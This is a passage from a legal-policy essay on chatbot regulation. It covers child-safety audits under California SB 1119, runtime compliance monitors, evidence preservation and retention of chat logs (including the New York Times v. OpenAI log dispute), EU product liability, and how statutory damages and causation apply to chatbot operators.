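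SB 1119 combines duties in individual conversations with risk assessments and audits. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each type of harm the law covers and describe how the operator ran them. An operator that used only publicly available tests must justify that choice. Every operator must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

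An outside auditor must check the operator's compliance by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's first release if that is later, and every two years afterwards. The operator also needs an audit before a substantial modification that its own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. The auditor must report any material deviation from the law. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so a small companion app could go without an outside audit for more than four years after the main duties begin.

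China has gone further in requiring providers to report to regulators. Its measures on services offering sustained emotional interaction, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, took effect on 15 July 2026. A provider must submit a security assessment to the provincial internet regulator when it launches such a service, makes major changes to it, or passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The regulator reviews these assessments every year and can inspect the provider's premises.

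According to Geopolitechs, many provisions in the December 2025 draft concerned how to respond to users at risk, while the final version puts more weight on governing risky services and functions. The final version also dropped a requirement for a person to take over the conversation in extreme cases. But it still includes two duties that apply to one user in one conversation. A provider must promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact if it discovers that a user has clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide, and it must give a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

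Auditors can check system-level duties more easily than millions of separate conversations, but they can miss rare failures. If a service fails in 0.1% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. An auditor would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. SB 1119 gives auditors access to the documents they reasonably need but does not expressly require them to read any conversations.

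Audits also go out of date. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, calls the assumption that a system remains compliant after its assessment a "compliance fiction", since users may start asking things that nobody tested. The trade group TechNet objected that SB 1119's audits are expensive and not necessarily better for safety than a company's own evaluations. That may be true of a company with an excellent safety team, but without an outside check the public has no good way to tell which companies have such a team.

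### What a good average leaves out

The referrals a service makes in 99.9% of other cases do not help a user in crisis who receives none. If the statute applies only to the system's overall performance, that user may have no claim under it. In an ordinary negligence claim, the user would have to prove that the company was careless in its design or testing, which the user never saw. Even a carefully designed and tested system can harm someone, and system-level duties do not settle who should bear the loss.

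One solution is to use different standards for punishment and compensation, as SB 1119 does in part. Public prosecutors can obtain civil penalties only for negligent or intentional violations. But a child who suffers actual harm from a violation of certain duties can sue for damages, and the statute doesn't require proof of negligence.

If an unforeseeable fault disables the timer for SB 1119's one-hour session limit, the operator should owe no penalty, but it might have to compensate a child who can prove that the extra hours caused harm. A chatbot encouraging self-harm is a more serious failure, but the operator violates that part of the law only if it fails to take reasonable measures to prevent it. A child harmed by a reply that got past reasonable measures therefore has no claim under SB 1119.

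Legislators could help such children by reversing the burden of proof. If a transcript showed that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, the court would presume that the operator's measures were inadequate unless the operator proved otherwise. A careful operator would still have a defence, but it would have to prove its care itself, and it is the party that holds the test results.

### Turning a legal rule into an automatic check

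An operator can also try to catch a violation before it reaches the user. This requires turning the legal rule into conditions that a program can test during the conversation. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) gives such conditions for four principles in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: consent, using data only for declared purposes, using no more data than necessary, and erasing data on request.

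Their monitor, C-Trace, checks an AI agent's messages and its use of tools, such as a program that sends emails. It works in four steps:

1. It records each step of the conversation as an event, such as a user's message, a tool call, a consent or an erasure request.
2. It labels the event with the kinds of personal data involved and the purpose.
3. It tests the event against the four rules, using everything that has happened so far.
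4. It allows the event, removes the offending data or blocks the event, and records the decision.

Under the erasure rule, for example, no event after a request to erase a person's data may disclose that person's identity. The consent rule requires an earlier consent event for the same purpose, unless the law allows that purpose without consent.

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," and the agent tries to send a marketing email. The monitor checks for a recorded consent, which only the app's opt-in feature can create, finds none, and blocks the email. A filter that examines one message at a time could not make this check. In the tests, Microsoft's Presidio, a program that detects personal data, stopped very few of the consent violations because it did not track earlier events.

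The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents, for shopping, air travel, medical records and opening bank accounts. They used 1,600 conversations designed to provoke violations and 400 harmless ones. When the labels were exactly right, the monitor blocked every violation and raised no false alarms. This result is unsurprising, because a correctly programmed rule will always catch a violation if it receives the right facts.

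The more useful result is what happened when the researchers added errors to the labels. In the worst cases, the monitor's error rates were:

| Error rate in the labels | Violations missed | False alarms in harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The false alarms came mainly from the shopping and airline agents at the 10% level, and the bank agent had none at any level. The researchers introduced the errors at random, but real software may repeatedly misread the same dialect or phrasing. They also used a small, older model and set it up not to refuse requests, so the tests measure how well the monitor works, not how often commercial agents break the law.

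An operator could build a similar check for the duty to ask about other medicines before recommending one. When the model drafts a reply that recommends a medicine, the program would search the conversation for a question about other medicines. If it found none, it would hold the reply and send the question first. The search is easy to program, but recognising a recommendation is harder, because the program must distinguish "ibuprofen might help" from "my doctor told me to avoid ibuprofen".

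*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes timing each check according to the kind of rule. A program should test a rule that must never be broken before or during an action, may test a more flexible rule afterwards, and should send doubtful cases to a person. In a simulated purchasing task, this design prevented all violations of the strict rules when the checks were exact. Violations increased when the checks contained errors, as in the experiment by Kahani and colleagues.

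Even an accurate program can apply the wrong reading of the law. Kahani and colleagues gave the text of the GDPR to the same AI model that ran their agents and asked it to judge a sample of the violations. The model agreed with their classification in every erasure case but in only 71% of the consent cases, partly because people can disagree about when a company needs consent. Besanson warns that a program that correctly enforces a mistaken rule is still "auditable against the wrong specification".

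### Which duties need judgement

Most duties contain one part that software can check and another that depends on the meaning of the conversation:

| Duty | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | The notice appeared before the first reply | Whether the notice is clear, which a regulator can decide once for all users |
| One-hour limit for children | The timer ended the session | Whether the user is a child, if there is no reliable age information |
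| Question about other medicines | The question came before the recommendation | Whether a reply recommends a medicine |
| Crisis referral | The crisis line appeared | Whether the user expressed a suicidal thought |
| Suitable investment advice | The service asked about debts and savings | Whether the investment suits the user |
| SB 1119's measures against flattery "disproportionate to the context" | Very little | How much praise the context justifies |

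Operators may want to use another AI model for these judgements. Dussert tested four models small enough to run on a laptop, using 49 pairs of prompts and replies and yes-or-no questions about legal criteria such as data protection and transparency. The models agreed with the annotated answers 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, compared with about half for a coin toss. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Today's strongest models would probably do much better, but an operator should still test its chosen model in the same way before relying on it.

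Dussert suggests using several AI judges and sending a case to a person when the judges disagree. People would then review the cases where the law is unclear, but would miss those in which every judge makes the same mistake. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who receive too many requests under time pressure may approve them without proper scrutiny. An operator with an overworked review team might satisfy a duty to maintain a protocol, but a court applying a duty of care could still find the operator negligent.

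## Preserving evidence of what was said

A regulator or court can judge whether most duties in a conversation were met only if it can establish what the user and the chatbot wrote and what appeared on the screen. Jake Moffatt had a screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's reply about bereavement fares, and the airline admitted that the words were misleading. Another company might dispute a screenshot, with some reason, since anyone can alter one in a few minutes. A screenshot also provides little evidence of why a reply was wrong.

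### What a usable record contains

A conversation record consists of the transcript and the data needed to interpret it. For the user who feels dizzy and asks whether to stop a medicine, a usable record would contain:

| Item | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| Messages, including edited and regenerated ones | What the user disclosed and what the chatbot answered |
| Time of each message | Whether the chatbot asked about other medicines before it answered |
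| Model version and settings | Which model wrote the reply, and whether the operator already knew of a fault in it |
| System instructions | Whether the operator told the chatbot to ask about other medicines |
| Stored memory | Whether the service already held the fact that the user takes a blood thinner |
| Retrieved material | Whether a false statement came from a web page or from the model |
| Filter results | Whether a filter flagged a message, and what happened next |
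| Notices and buttons shown | Whether a disclosure or a crisis line reached the user's screen |

Operators can easily overlook notices because the app often displays them separately from the model's text. A transcript may therefore omit a notice that every user saw.

Only some of this data is personal. The messages and the memory concern one user, but millions of conversations may share the same model version and system instructions. The operator can store each version of the instructions once and put its reference number in the record of each conversation that used it.

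### Why rerunning the conversation doesn't reproduce it

An operator that keeps only the user's messages may not be able to recover a reply by entering them again, because a model usually generates each word, or piece of a word, with some randomness. If a reply has 200 pieces and the model had a 90% chance of generating each of them, the chance of getting the same reply again is 0.9<sup>200</sup>, or less than one in a billion.

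Switching off a model's randomness does not guarantee that it will give the same answer each time. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers can differ because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can vary with how many other requests the server is handling.

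By the time of a lawsuit, the operator may also have retired the model, rewritten the system instructions and updated the filters. The user's stored memory will have changed, and the web pages that the chatbot looked up may have changed too.

Rerunning a conversation is still useful for judging the system. If the operator has kept the old model and all the inputs, an expert could run the conversation 1,000 times and might find that the chatbot tells the user to stop taking the medicine in 300 of the runs. That would be strong evidence that the service was badly designed, but it would not prove what the chatbot told this user.

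### Detecting changes to a record

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces a code of 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code.

An operator can link the hashes of successive messages in a chain:

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub>, m<sub>n</sub>)

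Here m<sub>n</sub> is the nth message with its time and other data, h<sub>n−1</sub> is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. If an employee later changes "don't stop taking it" to "stop taking it" in the third message, the third hash and every later hash will no longer match.

The employee could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator must send the final hash to somebody outside the company, such as the user or a timestamping service, soon after the conversation. The operator can also digitally sign the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature shows that the record came from the operator, so the operator can't easily disown it later.

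These methods can show that somebody changed a record after the operator hashed it, but not that the record was accurate or complete to begin with. An operator could, for example, leave out an embarrassing filter result before hashing. Numbering conversations consecutively makes it harder to omit a whole conversation.

An operator can erase a message and keep its hash, and the rest of the chain can still be verified. The operator should add random data to each message before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could guess a short message such as "yes" and use the hash to confirm the guess. It can then erase the random data along with the message.

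### How long companies must keep records

Financial firms have the most demanding rules on keeping conversations. The laws on AI require much less:

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 16 | Calls and electronic messages about clients' orders, even if no trade follows | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks | Nobody may be able to alter or delete the original, and clients can request a copy |
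| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers' written communications about their business | Three years | Unalterable storage, or an audit trail that can recreate the original |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | Six months | Events that help to identify risks, with no general duty to keep transcripts |
| SB 1119, section 21812.5 | Certain children's conversations about self-harm | Three years | Usable and exportable |

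The financial rules apply whether or not anything went wrong, which matters because nobody knows at the time which call will lead to a complaint. A broker must keep the messages in which its chatbot discusses shares with customers, but the operator of a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same answer doesn't have to store anything under these rules.

The AI Act's logging duty will not fill this gap. It applies to high-risk systems, which most chatbots are not, and a log could show that a filter was triggered at 10.14 pm without showing what the user wrote.

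### Children's conversations about self-harm

Section 21812.5 of California's SB 1119, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, is closer to a duty to keep the conversation itself. According to the text on GovBuddy, the duty begins in either of two situations:

- the operator has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, or
- the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

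The operator must then preserve any record of the child's conversations that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. The operator may not delete the child's account while it is associated with such a record.

The first trigger leaves a large gap. If an operator responds to an imminent threat by offering a crisis line instead of notifying a parent, as SB 1119 allows, it does not have to keep anything under section 21812.5 unless it later learns of a death or serious self-harm. By then it may have deleted the conversation under its ordinary policy. A legislator could close the gap by making the duty to preserve start when the operator determines that a threat exists, whichever response it chooses.

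Three years may also be too short. California generally gives people two years to sue over a personal injury, and for a child that period does not begin until the child turns 18. Someone harmed at 13 could therefore sue at 19, three years after the operator was free to delete the record. The section also doesn't define a record of a conversation, so an operator could argue that it has to keep only the messages, not the model version or the filter results.

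### The conflict with privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, debts and crimes, and keeping these conversations for a long time leaves them available to people the user never had in mind. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. Users can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company can refuse if it must keep the data by law or needs it for legal claims. A clear retention statute can therefore override a user's request. A company would find it much harder to justify keeping every chat for ten years in case somebody sues.

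The conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy is most direct in temporary chats, because the user has chosen a mode in which the operator promises to delete the conversation. A person who asks about an HIV test on a shared computer has a good reason to choose it. But an operator could also make temporary chats the default so that it holds very little evidence against itself.

Stored conversations can leak. In 2020 a criminal who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, blackmailed patients individually and published some of their therapists' notes. An operator's contractors may also read chats. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review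 Millions Of Private Chats*.

Police can also obtain stored chats, generally with a warrant in the United States. In 2022, Nebraska police obtained Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and prosecutors used the messages against both. Questions to a chatbot about the same pills would be just as useful to a prosecutor. An operator cannot hand over a conversation it no longer has, which is the best privacy argument for short retention periods.

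### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A copyright lawsuit has tested these conflicts on a very large scale. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to build AI products. A federal court in Manhattan now handles the case together with similar ones, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations because they could show how often users received copied text.

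OpenAI normally erased deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* points out that the order also covered output that paying customers obtained through OpenAI's API. The order therefore affected millions of people who were not involved in the lawsuit.

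According to a court order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it had destroyed could not add much. But deleted chats may differ from the rest, because someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall had a reason to delete the conversation.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The company could resume its usual deletions but had to keep the data it had already set aside.

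By then, the publishers had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample but then refused to hand over all of it. Wang ordered it to do so. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, citing users' privacy, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called that concern "simply a pretext".

OpenAI also appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), it argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims about ChatGPT's output. Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to prevent the *Times* from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant.

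The first version of the sample, which OpenAI delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions made with an AI tool, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. Logs from after that point would provide little evidence of what the unfiltered service did, which is a good reason to include filter versions in a record.

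In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They alleged that the company had:

- deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them,
- continued deleting after the May 2025 order,
- replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error, and
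- told the court that it could not search its logs for the publishers' articles, although it had tools for doing so.

OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

The publishers wanted the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI relied on it in October, telling the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

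The replacements probably matter less to that rate than the publishers suggest. If the 5% of conversations that OpenAI had deleted were ten times as likely as the others to contain copied text, an intact sample would have contained about 35 reproductions instead of 24, which is still very few. But at a rate of 24 in 20 million, 10 billion conversations would contain 12,000 reproductions, and ChatGPT has produced tens of billions of conversations. The publishers would need the other logs to find most of those reproductions.

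### Who can obtain a record, and what follows if it is missing

Users can often download their own chats, and both the GDPR and California's privacy law give them a right to a copy of their personal data. The copy will include their messages, but often not system instructions or filter settings, which an operator may regard as trade secrets. SB 1119 leaves parents free to request a child's data under California's privacy law. This will help a parent investigating an injury, but it could expose a child who has told a chatbot about abuse at home. The GDPR doesn't cover the data of people who have died, so a bereaved family may depend on national law or on unlocking the person's phone.

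Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. In US federal courts, a company must start preserving records when it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. For most harmful conversations, this duty begins too late. If a user is injured in March and writes to the operator in June, the operator may have deleted the chat in April without breaking any rule.

The consequences of losing evidence depend largely on the company's intent. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as barring the company from using what remains. The court can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only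 if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Users will rarely prove that intent when an automatic schedule deleted the records.

A statute can be stricter. Telemarketers, for example, can violate the FTC's rule simply by failing to keep the required records. For chatbots, a legislature could require courts to presume that the user's account of a conversation is true if the operator lacks a record it had a duty to keep. The operator could still rebut that account with other evidence.

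### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European Union countries must adopt a rule of this kind by 9 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

The directive makes this easier in two steps. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Courts can require evidence in an understandable form, and can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a document or attends a hearing, according to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

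- the company fails to disclose the relevant evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, was likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

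Suppose the dizzy patient stops her medicine on a chatbot's advice, has a seizure and sues, with a screenshot as her evidence. If the operator has the full record and refuses to disclose it, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the operator's disposal. If the operator had already deleted the record under an ordinary 30-day policy, the presumption doesn't clearly apply under the directive, so a company that keeps fewer records may be better off. The patient could still rely on the presumption about technical complexity.

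Two other limits of the directive matter for chatbots. First, it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a European customer in Moffatt's position. Second, its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper did not become a defective product by printing a health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An operator could argue that its chatbot's false advice is likewise only information. The comparison seems weak, because the software itself generates the advice and the directive expressly covers software, but courts will have to settle it.

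Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* explains that the directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Many countries have been slow to prepare. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished, and 12 others as having drafts ready. Germany planned to have its law in force on the deadline, although a business group's *PLD implementation tracker* describes the disclosure duties and presumptions as particularly challenging for German law. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

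A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered claims based on fault, where the claimant must show that somebody was careless. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

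Chatbot users lost less from the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive than its name suggests. The directive's disclosure rules would not have covered most chatbots, because they aren't high-risk systems. Its presumption about causation could have helped people with financial losses, who must now rely on national law.

### Keeping everything, keeping flagged conversations or giving users a copy

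If an operator keeps every conversation for years, a court can examine any complaint and an auditor can draw a random sample. This is the best option for evidence, but it is also the worst for privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont, who said of OpenAI's objections that companies that "really cared about privacy" would not collect all this data.

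Keeping only flagged conversations greatly reduces the data stored. The crisis detector in the earlier example would flag 11,335 of a million conversations, or about 1.1%. But it would miss 150 real crises, and those are the conversations in which the user is least likely to have received a referral. The missed detection would both cause the breach and leave no record of it. Flagged conversations are also not a random sample, and a crisis detector would not flag a conversation in which a chatbot recommended ibuprofen to somebody taking a blood thinner.

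Alternatively, the operator could give the user a signed copy of the conversation and delete its own. The copy would contain the messages, the times, the notices shown and reference numbers for the model and system instructions. The user could later prove what the chatbot wrote, and a thief who broke into the operator's servers would find no transcripts. But people lose phones, and a user in crisis is unlikely to store a transcript carefully. A controlling partner might also find the copy. Regulators would see only the conversations users chose to send them, so they could not estimate how often the service fails.

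A statute could combine these methods by setting different rules for each part of a record. Operators could keep model versions, system instructions and filter settings for many years, since these reveal nothing about individual users. They could keep ordinary messages for perhaps 90 days. During that time, a user who had been harmed could ask for a longer hold, and auditors could draw samples. Flagged conversations could stay in restricted storage for longer, and any user could download a signed copy. Adults could still delete a chat or choose a temporary one if the operator warned them that they might be giving up evidence.

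## Counting violations and enforcing the duty

A complete record can prove a breach, but it doesn't determine how much the operator must pay or who can make it pay. If a fault hides a required notice in 1,000 conversations, the operator might owe $15,000 under one state's law and $20 million under another's, depending on what counts as one violation.

### Who can enforce the statutes

California's SB 243 lets injured users sue the operator of a companion chatbot (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) gives users nearly the same right. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) makes any violation a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the AI companion law (New York State Senate, *Section 1703*, 2025). The version of SB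 1119 on GovBuddy combines public penalties with limited private suits.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Amount | What a private claimant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | "Injury in fact" |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Loss of money or property, or "other injury in fact" |
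| Washington, HB 2225 | Attorney general and injured users | Actual damages in private suits, with a possible increase | Injury to business or property |
| New York, section 1703 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day | Private suits not available |
| California, SB 1119 | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits | Actual harm |

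Private suits are a weak way to enforce notice requirements, because a user who never saw a notice may not know that one was due. Oregon relies on them entirely. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* points out that the state's law provides no enforcement by the attorney general. California partly remedies this weakness through its Unfair Competition Law, which generally lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each violation of another statute, probably including SB 243.

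Washington's attorney general and private claimants can both enforce HB 2225, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Courts may increase a claimant's damages to as much as three times the loss, with a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington’s New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. But the Consumer Protection Act compensates only injury to business or property, so a user could recover subscription fees but would need a separate claim, such as negligence, for a physical injury.

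SB 1119 also restricts private claims. A financial loss must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Families can't use the statute to sue over a sale of their child's data or a failure to preserve conversations, which leaves prosecutors to enforce those duties. When SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, the $1,000 minimum in damages for breaching them will disappear too.

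### What counts as one violation

Neither California nor Oregon defines "violation". Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that claims under Oregon's law could therefore accumulate with each instance of noncompliance.

Suppose 400 users have a total of 1,000 conversations without a required notice, and the chatbot sends 20 replies in each. Suppose also that only 20 of the users, who had 50 of the conversations, can prove an injury. At $1,000 per violation, the operator would owe:

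| Unit | Violations | If everyone could recover | If only the 20 injured users could |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 400 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Conversation | 1,000 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Reply | 20,000 | $20 million | $1 million |

The injury requirement reduces every total by 95%, but counting replies still produces a total 20 times as large as counting conversations. A court could reduce the totals further by awarding damages only for the violation that caused the injury. Each injured user might then recover $1,000, for a total of $20,000. SB 243 is unclear about whether a user who proves one injury can also recover for violations that did no harm.

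Counting each reply as a separate violation is hard to justify when an operator fails to give an opening notice, because it had to give only one. Other duties can recur within a conversation. In a ten-hour conversation, an operator could miss Oregon's three-hour reminder for minors three times, in addition to the opening notice. A user may also express suicidal thoughts several times, and a court might count each missed referral separately if it considers a missed referral a violation at all.

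In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), California's supreme court considered penalties against a company whose salespeople had allegedly made many false statements while selling encyclopedias door to door. The court held that the number of violations depended on how many people heard the false statements, not on how many statements each person heard. The case concerned public penalties rather than private damages, but its reasoning favours counting users over replies.

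New York's daily penalty depends on how long a fault lasts. The faulty update in the earlier example, which hid 1,000 notices in one afternoon, would cost the operator at most $15,000. Missing about three notices a day for a year, a similar total, could cost almost $5.5 million. This gives operators a strong reason to repair faults quickly, but the maximum penalty for a one-day fault is the same whether it affects one user or a million.

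SB 1119 applies its penalty "per affected child", which is a clearer unit than SB 243 provides. If one negligent fault hides notices from 100 children, the maximum is $500,000, however many replies they received. SB 1119 doesn't define a single violation, so prosecutors could argue that a second faulty update allows a second penalty for each child. Judges can impose less than SB 1119's maximums, whereas SB 243 sets a $1,000 minimum and gives them no express power to reduce it.

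### What counts as an injury

National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) predicts extensive litigation over the meaning of "injury in fact" in SB 243. The phrase comes from the rules on who may sue in federal court, which require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue over the bureau's careless procedures.

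A missing AI notice likewise injures some users and not others. A user who sent money to a chatbot's character because he thought it was a woman has a clear injury. The missing notice changed nothing for a user who knew all along that she was talking to a machine. Users who felt humiliated when they learned the truth fall in between. SB 243 does not require a loss of money or property, which suggests that some emotional injuries are enough.

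### Robocalls and the limits of due process

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act bars certain calls with a recorded voice unless the recipient has consented. Recipients can claim their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and courts can award up to $1,500 for a wilful violation. Each call is a separate violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022).

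ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products through a network of promoters, used recorded calls to win back people who had left. Its automated system could place tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button. Lori Wakefield, who had left in 2013, received five recorded messages in April 2015 and sued on behalf of everyone the company had called this way. A jury found that ViSalus had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls, and at $500 per call it owed $925,220,000.

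In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (Tallman, 2022), a federal appeals court held that an unwanted call is a concrete injury, even if the recipient loses no money. This makes robocalls easier to sue over than missing chatbot notices, because a robocall disturbs the recipient, whereas chatbot users usually start the conversation.

The court then considered whether the total violated due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary deprivation of property. Under a 1919 Supreme Court decision, statutory damages violate it if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The appeals court held that a total can fail this test even if the amount for each violation is lawful. It sent the case back to the trial court with seven factors to consider:

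1. the award to each claimant,
2. the total award,
3. the nature and persistence of the violations,
4. how much the defendant was to blame,
5. awards in similar cases,
6. whether the violations were substantive or technical, and
7. the circumstances of the case.

The court stressed that a total will fail the test "only very rarely", because legislatures may choose severe penalties. An operator that owes $20 million for missing notices therefore can't count on a court to reduce that amount on constitutional grounds.

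In February 2024, the trial court avoided setting a limit by ordering class members to submit claims first (Klotz, 2024, *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*). If they claimed no more than 15% of the money, the judge thought a constitutional problem was unlikely, and the court might return the rest to ViSalus. Klotz objects that the judge did not explain why 15%, or about $139 million, would be acceptable.

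Low participation is common in such cases. In another robocall class action, 1,266 of 12,757 class members submitted valid claims, according to JD Supra's *A Decade of Litigation*. If the same share of class members submitted valid claims against ViSalus, the company would pay about $92 million. But a chatbot operator often has its users' email addresses and records of their conversations, so a court could arrange to pay users without requiring them to submit claims.

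At $1,000 per violation under SB 243, omitting a required notice from a million conversations would cost a company $1 billion if every user could prove injury. A legislature can prevent such totals more reliably than a court can. The Congressional Research Service lists several models, including a range of damages from which judges choose, a list of factors they must consider, and a cap on liability in class actions. Under the Truth in Lending Act, for example, a lender's total liability in a class action cannot exceed $1 million or 1% of its net worth, whichever is less.

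In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the fast-food chain White Castle could violate the state's biometric privacy law each time an employee scanned a fingerprint. The company estimated that it could owe $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. A chatbot statute could avoid the same dispute by allowing each user one recovery for each continuing fault.

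### Proving that a conversation caused harm

Penalties and fixed damages for small injuries are poor compensation for a death or a psychotic episode. To recover damages for such harm, a claimant must prove that the company's wrongdoing caused it. This was fairly easy for Jake Moffatt, who bought a ticket after one false answer about bereavement fares. It is much harder for someone who talked to a chatbot hundreds of times while also coping with depression, a divorce or drug use.

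Claimants first have to show that chatbots can cause the type of harm they allege, and then that one did so in their case. Whether chatbots can cause psychosis is disputed. To decide whether a defendant caused the harm in a particular case, California courts generally ask whether its conduct was a substantial factor. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened anyway. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, although they recognise exceptions.

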